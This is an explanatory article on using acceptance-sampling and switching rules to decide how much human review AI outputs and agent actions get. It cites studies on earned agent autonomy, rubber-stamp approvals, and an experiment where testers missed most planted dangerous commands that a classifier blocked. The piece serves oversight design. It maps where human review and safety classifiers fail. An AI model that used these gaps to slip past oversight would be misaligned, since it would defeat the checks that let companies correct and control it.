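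The gravity of an error in an AI output depends on how people use the output. A wrong figure may be harmless in an internal note but serious in a tax return. Srivastava proposes classifying a possible failure by the harm it could do without safeguards, even when safeguards are in place. Otherwise a company could describe a leak of medical records as minor because a filter usually prevents it.

### Faults too rare for a sample to find

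Suppose one AI output in 10,000 contains an intolerable fault. A sample of 125 has a 1.2% chance of including such an output. Even accurate reviewers would need about 80 lots on average to find the first one. By then the system would have produced about 160,000 outputs, about 16 of them with the fault. If reviewers miss 60% of these faults, they would need about 200 lots on average.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the fault is absent. If *n* independent reviews find nothing, the highest fault rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

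1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed for three limits, and the last row of the table continues the series.

| To show that the rate is below | Clean, accurate reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

At 125 reviews per lot and five minutes per review, 30,000 reviews take 240 lots and 2,500 hours. If reviewers miss 60% of defects, the customer would need about 75,000 reviews. The AI system would also have to stay the same throughout.

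A smaller AQL doesn't solve the problem. The smallest AQL in the American military tables is 0.01%, or one defect in 10,000 items. Its plan samples 1,250 items and allows no defects. If the true defect rate is ten times the AQL, the customer still accepts 29% of lots.

Testing a safeguard directly requires far fewer trials. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds, and a separate program blocks any refund above a fixed amount, whatever the agent requests. If the agent requests no excessive refund in 299 trials, and 299 deliberate attempts to get past the block all fail, then each failure rate is below 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits puts the rate of excessive refunds below 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. About 600 trials thus replace 30,000, provided the deliberate attempts resemble the requests the agent would make.

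### Actions that take effect at once

A customer who rejects a factory's lot of 2,000 items, 3% of them defective, prevents any harm from the 60 defective items. But if the items are payments that an agent has already sent, rejecting the lot is too late to stop the 60 wrong ones.

Tightened review doesn't prevent such harm either, because it only leads to more rejections after the fact. Under the factory rules, the first step that prevents further harm is discontinuation. At a defect rate of 3%, discontinuation under the 1989 rule comes after about 11 lots on average, and by then about 660 wrong payments have gone out.

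Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes according to how easily someone can undo them. The examples and the last column are additions.

| Class | Example | What a review can still do after the action |
|---|---|---|
| No external effect | Drafting a letter | Correct it before anyone uses it |
| Automatically reversible | Editing a file with saved versions | Restore the earlier version |
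| Reversible with effort or compensation | Paying the wrong company | Recover some or all of the money |
| Irreversible | Publishing a customer's private data | Help prevent the next case |

The company sets the lowest class of action for which the agent needs a person's approval. Requiring approval for every action would bring back approval fatigue, and reviewers would again miss rare faults. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, of which two are harmful, and both are among the 100 that would be hard to undo. A reviewer who sees only those 100 finds that one in 50 is harmful, rather than one in 1,000, and has 20 times as long to consider each.

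Approval is useful only if the reviewer can refuse. In Srivastava's framework, oversight fails the assessment if the reviewer can neither block nor reverse the action. Where a short delay does no harm, the company can also queue the agent's payments and release them at the end of the day. Reviewers can then sample the day's payments as a lot and reject the lot before any money leaves the account.

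## Review rules of this kind for AI outputs

Researchers and companies have proposed several rules for deciding when people can safely review fewer AI outputs, and some of these closely resemble switching rules. Most published tests of these rules cover a single decision, such as whether to accept one batch. They do not follow a system that qualifies for lighter review, loses it and qualifies again. Many users have relaxed their review without following any rule.

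### Judging one batch

Acceptance sampling already has a use in preparing data for AI models. People label thousands of examples, and a project manager checks some of the labels. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, observe that managers mostly choose the number of checks without justification. They show how to calculate the number of checks needed to estimate the error rate, and that acceptance sampling can reduce this number by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees.

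Acceptance sampling takes fewer checks than estimating an error rate because it only has to show whether to accept or reject a batch. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, a manager has to check about 456 labels. To accept 95% of batches with 3% errors and reject 95% of those with 7%, the manager has to check about 330, which is more than a quarter fewer.

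*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of such a decision further by letting an AI judge do part of the checking. The method builds on a test by Abraham Wald in which the reviewer updates the odds between two possible defect rates after every item and stops once the odds strongly favor one. For example, if the defect rate is either 1% or 3% and the reviewer starts with even odds, each defective item triples the odds of 3%, and each good one lowers them by about 2%. If the reviewer stops at 19 to 1 in either direction, they can accept the batch after about 145 good items in a row, or reject it after three defective items among the first 20.

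Ham and colleagues add a choice at each step of whether to ask the AI judge, ask a person, or ask a person only after seeing the judge's report. In numerical experiments, mixing these options cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. The customer also needs a pilot sample checked by both the judge and a person to learn how often the judge is wrong.

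*Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post on tianpan.co, applies the factory method to AI outputs most directly. It describes a team whose AI agents opened 40 pull requests (proposed changes to code) in a week. The team reviewed the six that touched payments, skimmed a few others and merged the rest. Such a team would not notice if the defect rate doubled, because it has never measured the rate.

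The post instead treats a week's routine updates from one workflow, or a day's 500 support-ticket summaries, as a lot with its own AQL. It suggests 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. If three of 50 sampled pull requests are defective, a person reviews the whole batch and audits the workflow's recent output. The post bases its argument on an analogy with factories, not on a trial.

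For a lot of 500, the military tables usually give a sample of 50, but the stricter limit of 0.1% requires a sample of 125 with no defective items allowed. A company that makes 500 refund decisions a day would have to review a quarter of them.

### Releasing answers that nobody reviews

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) covers review decisions about single answers instead of lots. In its setting, one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. The company releases an answer that reaches the required score and sends the task to an expert if none does.

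A higher required score doesn't always mean fewer errors among the released answers, because a stricter threshold also changes which answer the company releases. The company therefore has to find out from experts how good each rule is:

1. It runs the system on pilot tasks and gives each task a randomly chosen score threshold.
2. An expert judges the first answer that reaches the threshold.
3. For each combination of threshold and number of attempts, the company tests whether the error rate is below its tolerance, with a correction for testing many combinations at once.
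4. Among the combinations that pass, it chooses the one that seems to release the most answers.

The error rate among the released answers is then within the tolerance, with 95% confidence. For a tolerance of 5% and a single rule, experts must judge 59 answers and find no errors. With ten thresholds, a rule that uses all the permitted attempts is certain to pass after 125 error-free answers at its own threshold, and the other thresholds need separate judgements.

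Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports. As the number of expert judgements grew, the share of new tasks that the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with errors in about 1.2% of the released answers. Simple rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error tolerance or released at most 1.3% of the answers. The guarantee is strong, but experts still had to handle about three quarters of the tasks. The guarantee also depends on both models and the type of task staying the same, so a company that changes its model needs a new pilot.

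### Autonomy earned one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) comes closer to a full set of switching rules. It gives an AI agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, much as inspectors following the standards keep a separate record for each class of defect. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, later proposes outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

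Promotion depends on the *correction rate*, the share of outputs in a fixed-length window that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate gets too high or the requests become too unfamiliar.

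An agent that never needs correction can't meet the requirement for improvement, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. With windows of 125 outputs, an agent whose true correction rate stays at 1% meets the requirement by luck about 37% of the time, and one that stays at 3% meets it about 43% of the time. Only the ceiling, therefore, can distinguish a good agent from a poor one. ISO requires good quality but not improvement.

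In a pilot, Weber and Taneja tested parts of the system with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 after they turned an expert's working methods into instructions. It fell to 0.93 when the topics changed and recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers. They reported no confidence intervals and did not test the rules for promotion and demotion.

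Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, apply similar rules to the agent's methods. When an agent has solved the same kind of task many times, it can propose a fixed script for that task and use its slower reasoning only for the rest. A script has to pass four gates:

- the company must be able to return the work to a tested older method;
- the script must keep all the existing safety restrictions;
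- its steps must differ from the old method's no more than the old method's steps differ from one run to the next;
- it must do at least about as well in live use, and a person must approve the promotion.

The company can withdraw a script without anyone's authorisation, for example when a safety check fires or when the script and the agent's reasoning increasingly differ on requests that the system handles with both.

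In tests on turning questions into database queries, agents that reasoned afresh each time gave inconsistent answers to between 38% and 74% of 42 repeated questions, depending on the model. The scripts gave the same answer in all 456 repetitions. But the check that decides whether a script fits a request wrongly let through 2.6% of ordinary rewordings and 26% of requests near the boundary of the script's task. Comparing steps could not have caught 11 of 13 such failures at any setting.

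A script that mishandles one kind of request does so every time. Even a small random sample will soon include a failure if such requests are common, but a reviewer may not see one for months if they are rare.

### Comparison with ISO's rules

| | What earns lighter review | What ends it | Random review in the meantime | Quickest way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's reduced inspection | 10 to 15 good lots, steady production and consent | One rejected lot or irregular production | A sample from every lot | 10 lots and new consent |
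| Digital Apprentice | A low and falling correction rate, and consent | A high correction rate or unfamiliar requests | None specified | About three windows after a sudden fault, and new consent |
| Scripts for repeated tasks | Four gates, including a person's approval | A failed check, growing differences or a person's decision | Some requests run both ways | A new promotion, approved by a person |
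| Calibrated release | Enough expert judgements with few errors | No trigger in the rule itself | Only during the pilot | A new pilot |

ISO's rules and both of Weber and Taneja's proposals make autonomy hard to gain and easy to lose, and let only a person grant it. They differ more in the evidence they use. ISO counts the defective items in a random sample of known size. A correction rate depends on how many outputs people choose to check and how carefully they check them. Once an agent works alone, a person steps in only for exceptions, so corrections may become rare simply because few people are looking. Weber and Taneja recognise the danger of careless reviewers and recommend occasionally planting errors.

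The Digital Apprentice may also restore autonomy too quickly. After a sudden fault, an agent can qualify for promotion if its correction rate three windows later is lower than in the faulty window, which nearly any working agent achieves. The only protection is then the ceiling and the person who authorises the promotion, whereas ISO would require a new run of at least ten good lots.

Weber and Taneja's proposal for scripts goes further than ISO by also recording how long each reviewer takes, how often the reviewer rejects a proposal and whether the reviewer opens the evidence. The system stops admitting new scripts for a skill if approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and a quarter passes without a rejection, even when the agent's own record is perfect.

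*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists similar evidence that approval is genuine, including response times, edit and rejection rates, and the quality of sampled reviews. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

### How people relax review in practice

The blog post on acceptance sampling supports its case by citing a finding that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects show no recorded review. The figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 such requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found no recorded review for 20,621 of them. Other AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest, and only 16% of all the requests showed any human participation.

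But the figure doesn't show that people have relaxed their review of agents. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. People took part in about 30% of cases in both groups. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where 74% of the agents' requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues also warn that a maintainer may read a change and approve it without leaving a comment.

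They did find that 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. A company that counts comments as reviews would therefore overestimate how much its staff check agents' work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives better evidence that users change how they review as they gain experience. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked users by default to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening.

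The comparison has some weaknesses. It includes only people who had signed up within the previous five months, so those who reached 750 sessions used the agent about five times a day and may have been more trusting from the start. Some may also have changed a default setting that they never liked. Even if experience did make people more trusting, they relaxed their review without setting a sample size, a limit on defects or a condition for returning to stricter review.

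*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, suggests that users stay involved. They interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. But users can object to an answer without finding its hidden faults. When people left all the writing to the agent, the code introduced security weaknesses at 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several of its plans, with a separate AI classifier checking each action. In support of the decision, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that under manual approval, users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Users may read plans more carefully, but most of the single actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

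Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and this difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the company was testing its own product, and people may take more care with their own code than in a test environment.

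The experiment also shows that a tired person adds little to an AI check. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had let through. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

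Automatic approval in Claude Code also has a switching rule. It can return to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. As in a factory, the switch depends on recent behaviour, but the stricter setting relies on the kind of human review that did poorly in the experiment. Reviewers may do better after a series of blocks because they then have a reason to expect trouble. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

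### A scheme for 2,000 support-ticket summaries

Suppose a company uses an AI system to summarise 2,000 closed support tickets a week for its customers' files. Nobody needs the summaries at once, so the company can hold each week's batch until the review is over. A summary is defective if it misstates the customer's problem or what the company promised. The numbers match the running example, so the company can adopt the same plans and the American rules:

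- **Lot:** one week's summaries, all made with the same model version, prompt and tools.
- **AQL:** 1%.
- **Samples:** 125 summaries under normal and tightened review, and 50 under reduced review.
- **Triggers:** ten accepted lots with at most seven defective summaries in their samples earn reduced review, if the head of support agrees. Two defective summaries in a sample of 50 end it, and two rejected lots within five bring tightened review.
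- **Stop:** after five rejected lots under tightened review, staff write the summaries until the company has corrected the system.
- **Random audit floor:** at least 50 summaries every week, chosen at random after the system has written them. The company never skips a week.
- **Reset:** after any change to the model, prompt or tools, a system on reduced review goes back to normal review and starts a new record.

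The company also investigates every rejected lot immediately. If it can repair the system or return to an earlier version, it regenerates all 2,000 summaries and reviews a new sample of 125. This costs far less than reading the other 1,875 summaries, and a factory can seldom remake a batch so cheaply. The second sample does not count towards the record, just as a factory's resubmitted lots do not.

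### A year with a faulty update

Suppose 0.5% of the summaries are defective in ordinary weeks. In week 21, the model's developer changes the model but keeps its name the same, and the defect rate rises to 3%. The company doesn't know about the change, so it doesn't reset the review or run its saved test requests.

In this invented example, the week 21 sample contains one defective summary and the week 22 sample contains two. The company accepts both lots but returns to normal review. In week 23, it finds five defective summaries among 125, rejects the lot, traces the fault and changes to a model version that still works. The table assumes that reviewers are accurate and correct every defective summary they find.

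| Weeks | Review | True defect rate | Reviews | Faulty summaries released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Normal | 0.5% | 1,250 | 94 |
| 11–20 | Reduced | 0.5% | 500 | 98 |
| 21 | Reduced | 3% | 50 | 59 |
| 22 | Reduced | 3% | 50 | 58 |
| 23 | Normal, lot rejected | 3% | 125 | 0 |
| 23, written again | Normal | 0.5% | 125 | 9 |
| 24–33 | Normal | 0.5% | 1,250 | 94 |
| 34–52 | Reduced | 0.5% | 950 | 185 |
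| **Whole year** | | | **4,300** | **about 600** |

At five minutes each, the year's reviews take about 360 hours, compared with about 8,700 hours for reading all 104,000 summaries. Using normal review every week would require about 6,600 reviews. The 360-hour estimate assumes that the system qualifies for reduced review after exactly ten lots on both occasions, which happens about half the time at this defect rate. Each extra week of normal review adds 75 reviews.

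Only 117 of the released faulty summaries come from the update. The other 480 come from ordinary weeks, when quality is within the AQL and the company accepts nearly every lot. In a year without a faulty update, the company would review 3,350 summaries and find about 17 of the 520 faulty ones. Most of the reviewing therefore serves to protect against a decline in quality. If nobody reviewed anything and no customer complained, the fault would continue until the end of the year, and about 2,100 faulty summaries would go out.

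Once the company knows when the fault began, it can also have the summaries from weeks 21 and 22 written again. Sampling both new lots takes 250 more reviews, and about 20 faulty summaries remain in the files instead of 117.

The damage depends on luck and on how much the company knows about the update:

| Change while the system is on reduced review | Average number of faulty summaries released before the first rejection |
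|---|---|
| Rise to 3%, company unaware | about 170 |
| Rise to 3%, company resets to normal review at once | about 54 |
| Rise to 2%, company unaware | about 255 |
| Rise to 3%, company unaware, reviewers miss 60% of defects | about 1,300 |

If the developer announces the update, the reset prevents about two thirds of the damage even without a test beforehand. If the company doesn't know about the update, six or more lots with 3% defective summaries go through about 12% of the time, containing about 350 faulty summaries. As in the factory example, the smaller rise does more damage on average.

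Inattentive reviewers do the most harm. If they miss 60% of defects, the company accepts an average of about 22 faulty lots, or five months of summaries, before it rejects one. To measure the miss rate, the company could plant four known errors a week, which would add about 200 reviews to the year's 4,300. By the end of the year, it could estimate a 60% miss rate to within about seven percentage points.
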